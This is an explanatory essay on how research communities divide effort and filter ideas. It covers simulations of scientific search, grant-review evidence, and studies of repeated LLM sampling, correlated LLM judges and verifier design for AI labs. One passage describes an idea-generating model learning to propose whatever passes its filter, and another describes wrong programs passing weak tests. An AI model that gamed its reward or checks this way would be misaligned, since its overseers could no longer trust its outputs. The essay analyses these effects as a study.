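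Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed the two types. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of worthwhile squares discovered from 17% to 28%. They thought ten mavericks could not have found that many more by themselves, and concluded that the mavericks were leading stuck followers to better areas. Mavericks probably need more resources, since they can't borrow their neighbors' techniques and equipment. Weisberg and Muldoon therefore argued that the ideal community has many followers and a few mavericks.

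### Errors in the simulation

Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, read the program behind these results and found that it didn't match the published rules. In the program, controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time.

A single wrong symbol in the follower rule let followers move to a visited square that was only as high as their own, when the rule should have required a higher one. A follower alone on flat ground would step onto a new square, step back to the old one because it was visited and equally high, and repeat this forever.

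The table compares the original results for groups of ten with those from Alexander and colleagues' corrected version.

| Type | Found both peaks, original | Average rounds, original | Found both peaks, corrected | Average rounds, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

The mavericks no longer lead. With 200 scientists, the controls, who ignore everyone else, discovered 84% of the worthwhile squares in 200 rounds, compared with 51% for mavericks and 29% for followers.

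Mavericks also no longer stimulated followers to discover more. When Alexander and colleagues counted each type's discoveries separately, they found that 100 followers discovered 23% of the worthwhile squares when working alone and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group did better only because the mavericks made discoveries too.

Scientists can divide work by studying different things or by choosing what to study in different ways. Alexander and colleagues argue that the simulation gives no good reason to want scientists to differ in how they choose. They built a swarm in which the scientists spread out even though they all follow the same rule, steering away from anyone who gets too close and occasionally guessing the direction of the nearest peak. In half the runs, 100 of these scientists found both peaks within 37 rounds, while 100 mavericks needed 54.

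The two smooth hills also make it easy for scientists to learn from each other, since a good approach is always next to other good ones. Alexander and colleagues tried a landscape in which a scientist holds up to 96 beliefs and the value of each belief can depend on many of the others. Scientists could copy any change of belief that had worked for a colleague. How much this helped depended on the kind of landscape, which researchers seldom know. Copying made progress several times faster in most cases when values varied smoothly. It made almost no difference to the final result when the values of neighboring combinations were unrelated, because a change that helps one scientist may not help another who believes different things.

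*Value of cognitive diversity in science* (Pöyhönen, 2016) extends the original model and concludes that diversity and learning from others help only when the problem is hard enough.

### Scouts that others can follow

Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, also argued that the simulation never showed that followers were worth having, because even on the original figures a group made up entirely of mavericks did better than any mixture. Thoma attributed this to how the followers behaved. They spent much of their time repeating others' work, which brought no benefit in the model, and they couldn't see or reach anything more than one square away. By contrast, the economists who built on Keynes's *General Theory* didn't repeat his work, and they could hear of it without working on almost the same topic.

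In Thoma's version, no scientist repeats old work if something new is within reach. "Explorers" go to the unvisited square farthest from anything others have tried, while "extractors" go to the one closest to the best thing somebody else has found. Thoma also varied how far the scientists could see and move.

When explorers and extractors could move only one square, all-explorer groups did best. After 50 rounds, 40 explorers had found 15% of the total value on the landscape, while an even mixture of explorers and extractors had found 8%. With a range of three squares or more, mixed groups did best and all-explorer groups did worst. At a range of ten, extractors were more than four times as productive as explorers in the same group, but a group without explorers was slower and much less predictable. After 150 rounds, the standard deviation of its results was 12.5 percentage points, compared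 with 3.1 for a group with 40% explorers.

So the value of bold scouts depends on whether anyone can use what they find. But when scientists could jump anywhere on the landscape, the extractors all rushed to the higher hill and neglected the lower one, and progress was slower than at a range of ten.

Language models are trained on a wide range of text and can switch topics immediately, so AI agents are probably closer to Thoma's far-sighted scientists than to those in the original model. If so, the model supports using a mixture of bold and cautious agents, with some care to keep them from all working on the first promising result.

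### Good ideas with bad early results

In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported examining stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and finding no bacteria living there. Some doctors had suspected for decades that bacteria cause ulcers, but after this study nearly everyone worked on stomach acid instead. Palmer had used a stain that doesn't show the relevant bacterium well. Robin Warren saw it with a different stain in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall won the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine for showing that the bacterium is the main cause of ulcers.

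The philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled this kind of mistake in 2010. A group of scientists has two treatments. One works 50% of the time and the other 49.9%, but nobody knows which is which. In each round, every scientist tries whichever treatment currently looks better on 1,000 patients, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. The group succeeds if everyone is using the better treatment after 10,000 rounds.

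Scientists arranged in a ring, each hearing from only two neighbors, were more likely to end up with the better treatment than scientists who all saw everyone's results. When everyone sees all the results, one unlucky run can lead the entire group to drop the better treatment. Once nobody is using it, no new results come in to correct the mistake. In a ring, unlucky results spread more slowly, and somebody is usually still using the better treatment when its results improve.

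Stubborn beliefs have the same effect. Each scientist starts with an opinion that counts as much as data from a set number of imaginary patients. In the basic version, that number is at most eight per treatment, so the first real trial outweighs the opinion. When Zollman gave the scientists opinions worth thousands of patients, the ranking reversed, and the groups that shared everything did best. These groups tested both treatments for a long time and had enough evidence to agree in the end. Stubborn scientists in a ring often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds.

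Disagreement helps when it lasts for a while and then ends. The size of the effect and the best amount of communication depend on the model's settings.

A lab could imitate either remedy by keeping several groups of agents from seeing each other's results for the first few weeks, or by requiring a minimum number of trials before any agent drops an idea. Doing both risks spending too long on bad ideas. The remedies make false rejections less common but increase the time spent on the worse option. That extra time matters little when two treatments are nearly equal, but it could matter a lot when 99 ideas in 100 are worthless.

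### Diverse teams against the best team

Hong and Page (2004) reported in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a team picked at random from a large pool of capable problem solvers does better than a team of the pool's best individual performers.

In the simpler of their models, the possible solutions lie on a ring, and each has a value. A solver has a few step lengths, such as 1, 5 and 11. It checks the solutions that many places ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps helps. In a team, the next solver starts from there and can improve on that solution only if it has different steps. Page explained in the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* that the best solvers tend to approach a problem in similar ways, so they may not add much to one another.

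Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Thompson (2014) replied that their arguments were "fundamentally flawed". The main difficulty is that the theorem's assumptions already contain nearly all of its conclusion. It assumes that wherever a team gets stuck, somebody in the pool can improve on its solution, and that no single solver always finds the best answer. It also assumes a pool so large that it contains many copies of every solver, so the "team of the best" consists entirely of copies of one individual. A large random team, which includes every kind of solver, is then bound to win. The theorem therefore provides very little evidence about whether a university should prefer varied applicants to the strongest ones.

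Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the simulations in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

The theorem's strangest assumption is that a team of the best experts consists of identical copies. This is more realistic for AI models than for people, because labs do something close to it when they run their strongest model a hundred times. The copies don't behave quite identically, because sampling adds some randomness.

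### What carries over to AI

In nearly all of these models, anyone who tries an idea finds out how good it is. Kitcher assumes that every answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". Weisberg and Muldoon's scientists always learn the true height of a square by visiting it, without using up any resources. Thoma keeps that assumption, and Hong and Page's solvers all agree on the value of every solution. The models are therefore much more useful for deciding how to spread effort in a lab that already has a nearly perfect filter, such as a good checker, than in a lab whose filter is poor.

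Suppose we change Kitcher's example so that a method that fails to find the molecule's structure produces a convincing wrong one half the time, and chemists faced with two convincing answers pick one at random. Splitting the group 12 to 8 now leads to the right structure 58.9% of the time, no better than putting everyone on crystallography. It also leaves the chemists believing in a wrong structure 36% of the time, compared with 21% if they all use crystallography. If failed methods produce convincing wrong answers more than half the time, splitting the group lowers the chance of getting the right structure.

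Alexander and colleagues warn in a footnote that if a scientist visits a peak and misjudges it, mavericks may miss that peak for a very long time, because they avoid places someone has already visited. If a lab tells its AI agents to avoid one another's ideas, they could make the same mistake. To prevent this, the agents would need to know both whether an idea has been tried and how well it was tested.

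In Zollman's model, scientists get misleading results only through bad luck, which more trials would correct. Palmer's error was different, because another thousand biopsies with the same stain would probably have missed the bacteria again. A language-model judge that consistently underrates an unusual type of idea makes the same kind of error as the stain, and neither patience nor limited communication will fix it if every group of agents uses the same judge. Human science at least has many grant panels and journals, which don't all have the same blind spots.

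In the models, each additional researcher also adds a chance of success, but copies of one AI model produce many near-duplicate ideas. In Kitcher's terms, *k* is therefore small for every method the copies try, and *p* may be zero for methods they never propose.

The identical searchers in the swarm can spread out if they know where the others are. A lab can get some of that benefit by showing each agent what the others have tried and asking for something different. But the swarm's searchers can reach every approach on their map, while an agent can only choose among approaches its model can think of. To find other approaches, the lab needs a person or, in line with Iyengar's result, a model that succeeds where the first keeps failing.

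## What grant, review and publication records show

In most of those models, scientists learn what an idea is worth by trying it. Real scientists often need a grant first, and a panel of other scientists decides who gets one by reading proposals before the work is done. These panels are the closest human equivalent to a judge sorting a generator's untested ideas, and they have left decades of records.

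### How well panels pick winners

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Its review panels give each application a percentile score, where 0 is best, and the agency mostly funds applications in order of score until the money runs out.

The NIH funded 137,215 of its standard project grants, called R01s, between 1980 and 2008. Review scores one standard deviation worse (about ten points) were associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. Those figures compare grants from the same panel and year whose applicants had similar publication records, career stages and institutions, so the panels weren't just rewarding well-known applicants. The difference was larger for papers in the top 0.1% by citations, with 22% fewer for each standard deviation.

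But the score predicts the output of any single grant poorly. Among applications in the best 20 percentiles, it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in output (a correlation of about 0.1). Both results can hold because output varies so much between grants. The median grant led to 116 citations and the mean was 291, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 15% from the mean is about 44 citations, less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

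The correlation of 0.1 understates the panels' ability and makes them look nearly useless as filters, because it covers only funded applications. These had already outscored most of the others, so their scores were similar, and any filter looks weaker when scores vary little. If scores were spread evenly and the same straight-line relationship held for all applications, the correlation would be a little over 0.4. In the earlier example, a correlation that high was just enough for the bold generator to come out ahead with 100 ideas. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because the NIH has no comparable results for the applications it turned down.

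### How much reviewers disagree

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) avoided part of this problem in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* by running an experiment inside a real grant competition. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's faculty as reviewers and gave each a random block of 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10 for likely impact. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

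Differences between the proposals explained only 26% of the variation in reviewers' scores, and 19% came from some reviewers being more generous than others.

If we treat 26% as the correlation between two reviewers' scores, the average scores of two separate three-person panels would have a correlation of about 0.51. With 14 reviewers on each panel, it would be about 0.83. So when a funder relies on three reviewers, the score depends heavily on which reviewers it happens to pick, and adding more would remove much of that chance.

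But adding reviewers wouldn't fix a mistake they all make, and the experiment found signs that a panel's makeup matters as well as its size. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point out of ten between the closest and most distant reviewers. Because reviewers were assigned at random, this is good evidence that expertise itself made them harsher. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more flaws.

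Boudreau and colleagues also ranked the proposals using only the score from each one's closest expert. On average, a proposal moved 31.8 places from its position in the ranking by all reviewers. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places on average, so the expert and the crowd agreed only loosely. Some of the disagreement is noise from relying on one person's score. They argue that the experts were more discerning about the best proposals, because correcting for individual generosity and expertise made the two rankings differ more at the top. This is suggestive at most, since the experiment didn't measure how good the proposals really were and so can't show which ranking was better.

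### Whether reviewers penalize novelty itself

A filter that is discerning in general can still be wrongly skeptical of novelty. A librarian assigned standard subject terms to each proposal, and Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting the pairs of terms that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. After adjusting for other features of the proposals, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one on a ten-point scale. Most of that gap came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the least novel proposals, a bit more novelty raised scores.

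This is the study's most quoted result, but it is much weaker than the result about expertise. Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal. Without the adjustments, the penalty was only 0.25 points, with a standard error of 0.20, so the true penalty could easily be zero. The adjusted estimate uses just 689 of the 2,130 scores, or roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviewers each, which is few for an analysis that also adjusts for each proposal's individual topics. Boudreau and colleagues also say they can't rule out that the most novel proposals really were worse on average.

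Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, had far more data and found the opposite for novelty. They examined 103,164 rounds of NIH grants from 1980 to 2015, 45% of which the agency renewed. The NIH renewed grants more often when their papers used newer combinations of subject terms, but less often when the grants were riskier by any of the paper's four measures. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, after adjusting for the investigator, institution and type of grant.

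| Sign of risk in the papers from the earlier round | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|
| Large gap between the most and least cited papers | −9.5 points |
| Later research cites a paper without citing the work it built on | −11.1 points |
| Topics are new to the investigator | −6.9 points |
| Topics differ from those of others funded through the same panel | −4.0 points |

The studies may disagree about novelty because they measured it differently. Boudreau and colleagues counted pairs of terms that had never been used together before. Azoulay and Greenblatt counted pairs that had first appeared within the previous three years, which would include a lot of work in fashionable new areas. Reviewers could easily like such work and still dislike a proposal with no precedent. The NIH panels could also see what the earlier round had achieved, whereas the medical school's reviewers had only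 a short proposal.

Azoulay and Greenblatt state that their results are correlations. They couldn't read the renewal applications, so they inferred risk from the papers produced in an earlier funding round. Some investigators may not have applied for renewal. A large gap between an investigator's best and worst papers could mean the project was bold or just uneven.

Risk also matters to reviewers in a more controlled setting. *Peer review* (2022) reports an experiment in which reviewers scored imaginary proposals after reading invented comments that varied in the risks and weaknesses they described. The risks predicted scores more strongly than the strengths did, and reviewers disagreed partly because they interpreted the risks differently. Because the proposals were imaginary, rejecting them had no real consequences.

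None of this proves that reviewers are too cautious. They should mark risky projects down if those projects tend to fail and their successes don't make up for the failures. Azoulay and Greenblatt offer some evidence that the penalty is too large. Among grants that the NIH renewed, the riskier ones went on to produce papers that patents cited more often. This might mean that the riskier grants had faced a higher bar. It could also happen with the same bar for everybody if the riskier grants varied more in quality, because those that cleared the bar would tend to clear it by more. To know whether the bar is unfair, we'd need to compare risky and safe grants that were only just renewed.

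### What novel papers go on to do

Citation records better show what a funder loses by avoiding novelty. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, studied 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001. They called a paper novel if it cited journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations from distant fields.

Much like the output of a bold generator, the novel papers varied more in their citation counts, and highly novel papers were more likely to eventually be among the most cited. Over a short period, however, novel papers were less likely to be among the most cited, and they tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected.

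A funder that judges scientists by their last few years of citations will underrate those doing novel work, even if it is not biased against novelty. A lab that trains an AI judge to predict early citations or journal prestige could build in the same mistake, and the judge would look accurate on any test that used the same short-term measures.

The data are limited to published papers. If journals demand more from unusual papers, those published will look better than those submitted. Citations also measure attention, so a paper can be cited many times because it is wrong.

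A penalty for novelty hurts bold proposals most when they compete with safe ones for the same money. Suppose reviewers take two points off every bold proposal. The ranking doesn't change if all the proposals are bold, but if half are safe, the bold ones may all lose. A funder that can't make its reviewers less cautious can still set money aside for bold proposals and compare them only with each other.

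Funders could also consider how much reviewers disagree. They usually average reviewers' scores, and *Choose Your Moments* argues that this counts against novel ideas because they are less likely to get consistently high ratings. In its experiment, biomedical researchers choosing between proposals looked more favorably than funders do on those that divided reviewers. But Boudreau and colleagues found no more disagreement over novel proposals than over ordinary ones, and rewarding disagreement won't help a novel proposal if reviewers all give it low scores.

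### How tolerance for failure changes what scientists propose

Many of the boldest ideas may never reach a review panel, because scientists know how panels behave and write their proposals accordingly. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a program that gave out money quickly, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if free of funders' demands.

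*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence on this. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private funder, gives biologists long appointments, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific goals. The study compared changes over time in the output of 73 HHMI investigators and 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes.

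The HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the prizewinners, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also had 35% more flops, which the study defined as papers that did worse than the scientist's own least-cited paper from before the appointment. We'd expect more hits and more flops if they were taking more risks. But flops rose only about as fast as total output, while hits rose much faster. So the HHMI investigators' work also got better on average, in addition to being riskier, and the tolerance for failure may not be the reason.

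HHMI gave its investigators more freedom and time, but it didn't choose them at random. Matching them to other successful scientists can't rule out that HHMI picked people who were about to do great work anyway. The blog Nintil calls the effect "huge, perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the approach would scale beyond a small elite. Nobody knows whether a typical lab would do as well under the same terms.

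A newer scheme comes closer to separating the filter from the people. In 2019 the Austrian Science Fund started 1000 Ideas, which gives researchers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years to try ideas that may well fail. The fund hides applicants' names, and its scientific board screens the proposals for plausibility and risk. An international jury then decides which are good enough to fund, and a partial lottery chooses among them.

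Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes the consultancy Technopolis's evaluation of the lottery scheme. Citation outcomes varied significantly more than for the fund's ordinary grants. The lottery made winning money less closely linked to having a well-cited past and more closely linked to signs of novelty and interdisciplinary work. About a quarter of the grant holders said they had missed their original goals, though most had no trouble publishing something. In interviews, researchers said they had felt comfortable proposing speculative ideas they would have toned down for an ordinary grant.

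Changing how a funder treats failure seems to change what people propose, but the evaluation doesn't show how much each part of the scheme contributed. The scheme combined anonymity, a lottery, small grants and an open acceptance of failure, and it attracted a particular kind of applicant. A few years of citations also can't show whether the successes were valuable enough to make up for the failures.

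A lab can train an AI idea generator to be cautious even though the generator has no career to protect. If the lab rewards it only when its individual ideas pass the filter, it will learn to propose whatever passes, much as a scientist learns what a review panel likes. To keep it bold, the lab would have to reward it for the best idea in a batch and not penalize the failures.

### The ideas nobody followed up

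Nearly all of these studies can follow only the ideas that were accepted for funding or publication. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of the projects that funders reject. The rest continue in some form, often after changes or with other money, so a rejected project's later success doesn't show that the original proposal deserved a grant.

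About 1% of the funded grants in the NIH records had scores worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out. Officials funded them anyway, and they did better than their scores suggested. At least some good proposals were therefore ranked very low. But officials picked these grants for a reason, so we can learn little from them about the typical rejected proposal.

In a proposal published by Brookings (2023), Azoulay calls for research using the NIH's data on all its applications and for randomized trials of ways to make its reviewers less averse to risk. The application data would show whether risky proposals fare worse in review, but not what the rejected projects would have achieved.

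Funding lotteries leave some equally promising applicants without money purely by chance, so comparing winners with losers could show whether funding affects later output. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 for applicants who pass an initial review. In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues treated that lottery as a randomized trial and followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years, but the results were inconclusive. The British Academy has also drawn lots among good-enough applications for its small grants since 2022, and it extended the lottery to a second program in 2024, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*.

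The New Zealand trial was far too small to settle the matter. If outcomes varied as much as they do for NIH grants, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference in average citations.

More importantly, these lotteries don't show how often reviewers reject good ideas, because everyone in the draw has already passed review. Comparing winners with losers shows only how a grant affects applicants whom reviewers liked. To find out how often reviewers are wrong to reject a proposal, a funder would also have to fund a random sample of rejected proposals, which public agencies are understandably reluctant to do.

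A lab that uses AI to carry out its experiments could check much more cheaply whether its filter rejects excellent ideas, by running a random sample of the rejected ones. If one rejected idea in a hundred is excellent, the lab would have to run about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

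## Experiments with repeated sampling and imperfect filters

When problems have known answers, researchers can grade even the candidates that a filter throws away, which grant records don't allow.

### Coverage grows faster than the ability to select

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 independent answers to each problem from a range of language models. On 128 competition math problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems within 100 attempts, and to 98.4% within 10,000. Picking out the correct answers was much harder. They tried majority voting, which chooses the most common answer, and reward models, which are language models trained to score answers. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the method that improved most went from 40.5% correct to 41.4%.

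Majority voting fails here because it picks the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, more samples make the vote more certain without changing the result. The correct answers that raised coverage from 83% to 98% appeared perhaps once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, so a majority vote would almost never pick them.

Extra attempts helped far more when a checker selected the answer. SWE-bench Lite is a set of real issues from software projects, and a fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. Five attempts by DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct also resolved more issues than one attempt by GPT-4o, for a little over a quarter of the price.

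The coverage figures for math are somewhat inflated because they count a correct final answer even when the reasoning is wrong. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that solves 0.27% of MATH problems on the first try, reached 57% coverage after 10,000 attempts, and many of those successes were probably lucky guesses. Guessing doesn't work on competitive programming problems, and no Pythia model solved any of them in 10,000 attempts.

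### Wrong programs that pass the tests

Tests can also let wrong programs through. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) filtered programs using the ordinary tests from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to judge which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those by weaker models were more likely to fail the hidden ones. As a result, some models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

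Stroebl and colleagues then gave one point for a correct program and subtracted between zero and eight for a wrong one that was accepted. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For a weak model and a large penalty, it could be zero. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and the first program to pass on a hard task is more likely to be wrong.

Iyengar reexamined the same data and found what looks like the opposite. The ordinary tests accepted only 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of the wrong programs by GPT-4o. Both findings can be true, because a strong model's mistakes can be harder to detect but much rarer. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 2% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong programs pass. If every correct program passes, 15% of the weak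 model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's.

### How to split a budget between sampling and checking

Iyengar mainly asked how a lab should divide a fixed budget between generating candidates and checking them. The study used published data from seven benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) in math, science, programming and software engineering. The data cover 26 models, 175 software agents and six kinds of filter. Many of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are well below those of current models.

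On the 128 MATH problems, coverage again reached 98%, while majority voting leveled off near 43%. Adding a second model, Google's Gemma-7B, raised the success rate by 1.6 percentage points. It would have added five points if the two models' failures had been unrelated, but Gemma did poorly on most of the problems that Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost never solved. The models' solve rates had a correlation of 0.80 across problems, and both models failed on the same 38 problems at least 95% of the time.

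Software agents also have weaknesses in common. All 175 agents failed on the same 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark with human-checked problems.

Iyengar compared several rules of thumb with the best split in hindsight, and each lost at least 2.5 percentage points in at least one test. Always using the strongest model came within about a point of the best split on competitive programming, but lost about 12 points on MATH in tests with a simulated filter. At small budgets, the lab couldn't afford even one answer from the strong model, while three answers from a model an eighth of the price solved 36% of the problems.

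A filter should be stricter when there are more candidates to fall back on. An agent with one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified issue resolved 32.5% of them. When a language-model judge had to approve the fix first, the resolution rate fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good fixes and the agent had no second attempt. With two attempts, a lenient filter was worthwhile, and with four or more, so was a stricter one.

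The number of judges matters in some fields and not in others. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, a judge picked at random from eight language models accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted 95.5% and 53.4%. These are relative increases of 2.6% in true acceptances and 5.2% in false ones, so precision fell slightly. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote accepts nearly all of those.

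This did little harm, since the success rate changed by no more than 0.3 points, but the lab mostly wasted the money it spent on judging. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same nine calls reduced false acceptances by a quarter and increased correct acceptances by 7%. With 64 candidates, this raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

Instead of relying on rules of thumb, Iyengar labels a small pilot sample, estimates the error rates and correlations from it, and uses the success formula to choose the split. On new problems, the chosen split came within 0.8 points of the best one. But the pilot has to resemble the real job. When a small pilot consisted of the oldest software agents, every method badly underestimated what later agents could do.

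### Judges that make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer counted as correct. If the models had made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

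If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *c*, the panel carries about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *c*)

independent judges. The average correlation here was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges the lab added, the total could never exceed 1/*c*, or about 2.6.

More accurate judges aren't more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the formula above, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

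Adding weak judges to strong ones brings in more independent evidence but doesn't always improve the verdict. Six strong judges were equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and adding five small open models raised that to 3.8. The larger panel's vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second set of questions, about the safety of answers, the strong judges were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best.

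Researchers haven't established why judges share mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of it in either study. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations among accurate models and among models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that judges from different companies were about as correlated as three from Google. Changing the type of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of automated judge.

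Some of these shared mistakes may be problems with the labels. People often disagreed about Kohli's questions, so nine models that reject the human majority's answer may have settled on another reasonable reading. This matters less for math problems, where the answers that fooled most of Iyengar's judges were in fact wrong.

### Combining weak filters

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Weaver, a system that combines up to 33 judges and reward models. Some of these filters were far better than others, so a plain average gave the poor ones too much influence. A weighted combination, with weights set using a full answer key, beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points.

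A lab rarely has a full answer key, so Weaver estimates the weights from labels for about 1% of the questions and from how often the filters agree. If filters make independent mistakes, two accurate ones will often agree, while a filter that guesses will agree with the others only by chance, so the pattern of agreement shows roughly how accurate each filter is. With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver's picks were right 87.7% of the time on average, compared with 86.7% for single answers from OpenAI's more advanced o3-mini.

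This method assumes that filters make independent mistakes, which the studies of judges contradict. Two filters with the same blind spot make the same mistakes, so they agree often and Weaver will tend to overrate both. Iyengar's tests suggest that the results also depend on the subject. On MATH-500, the answer with Weaver's highest score was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it was right about 43% of the time, less often than with a single judge call.

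Kohli found less benefit from weighting. Even with access to the correct answers, established methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy the panel had lost to correlated errors. The two results are compatible because weighting helps when some filters are much better than others. That was true of Weaver's collection, but Kohli's nine judges had similar error rates, between 28% and 36% on the main set of questions.

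### Looking for errors one at a time

Asking the same judge more often soon stops helping, but asking it a narrower question can help more. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for labs where good solutions are rare and experts have little time to review them. The lab first decides what share of good solutions it can accept losing, such as 5%. The method is called one-sided because it caps only this kind of error, and within that limit it aims to reject as many wrong solutions as possible.

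The OSVerify system splits the judge's job between two models. The first divides a proof into parts, then into smaller parts, and lists anything that might be wrong at each level. The second checks each suspected error 16 times, deciding each time whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the share of "serious" verdicts for its worst suspected error, and the filter rejects the proof if that score is above a threshold.

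Judging a single suspected error is easier than judging a whole proof, so the second model will dismiss most of the first model's false alarms. This lets the first model raise criticisms boldly, even if many are wrong.

The table shows how often each method accepted wrong proofs while keeping at least 95% of the correct ones. All three rows are for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model that Nie and colleagues chose to imitate problems beyond a judge's ability. The judges had no answer key or proof checker.

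| Method | Undergraduate contest (Putnam100) | Hard2Verify | Research problems (FirstProof-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole proof | 61.6% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| OSVerify | 29.6% | 15.3% | 42.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training | 10.4% | 16.8% | 37.7% |

If one proof in 100 were correct, filtering by votes on the whole proof would leave experts about 65 contest proofs to read for each correct one. Filtering with the trained version of OSVerify would leave them about 12. For the research problems, the number would fall only from 68 to 40.

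These figures are probably optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they scored. On new problems, a threshold set this way might reject more than 5% of correct proofs. The method also suits proofs better than research proposals, because one serious error invalidates a proof, while a proposal with a serious flaw may still be worth fixing. Nie and colleagues have used the method on open conjectures, and human experts confirmed the results.

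### How training for correctness narrows a generator

Developers can also build a filter into the generator through training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to train models for math and code, the model tries each problem several times and a checker grades each attempt. Training then makes the passing attempts more likely.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set of math problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts.

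Yue and colleagues found little sign that luck explained the original model's success. They read its correct answers to 25 grade-school math problems that it rarely got right, and for 24 of the problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. They concluded that the training made models better at finding solutions they could already produce but did not teach them new ones. Training a model to copy a stronger model's reasoning did increase coverage.

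Others have disputed that conclusion. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training narrows a model at first but can broaden it if it continues long enough. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that coverage fell with longer training, but explained this differently from Yue and colleagues. During training, a model typically gets eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's success rate is probably around one in eight, so it would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. More training on that problem can't increase coverage, but it still makes the model's answers more alike.

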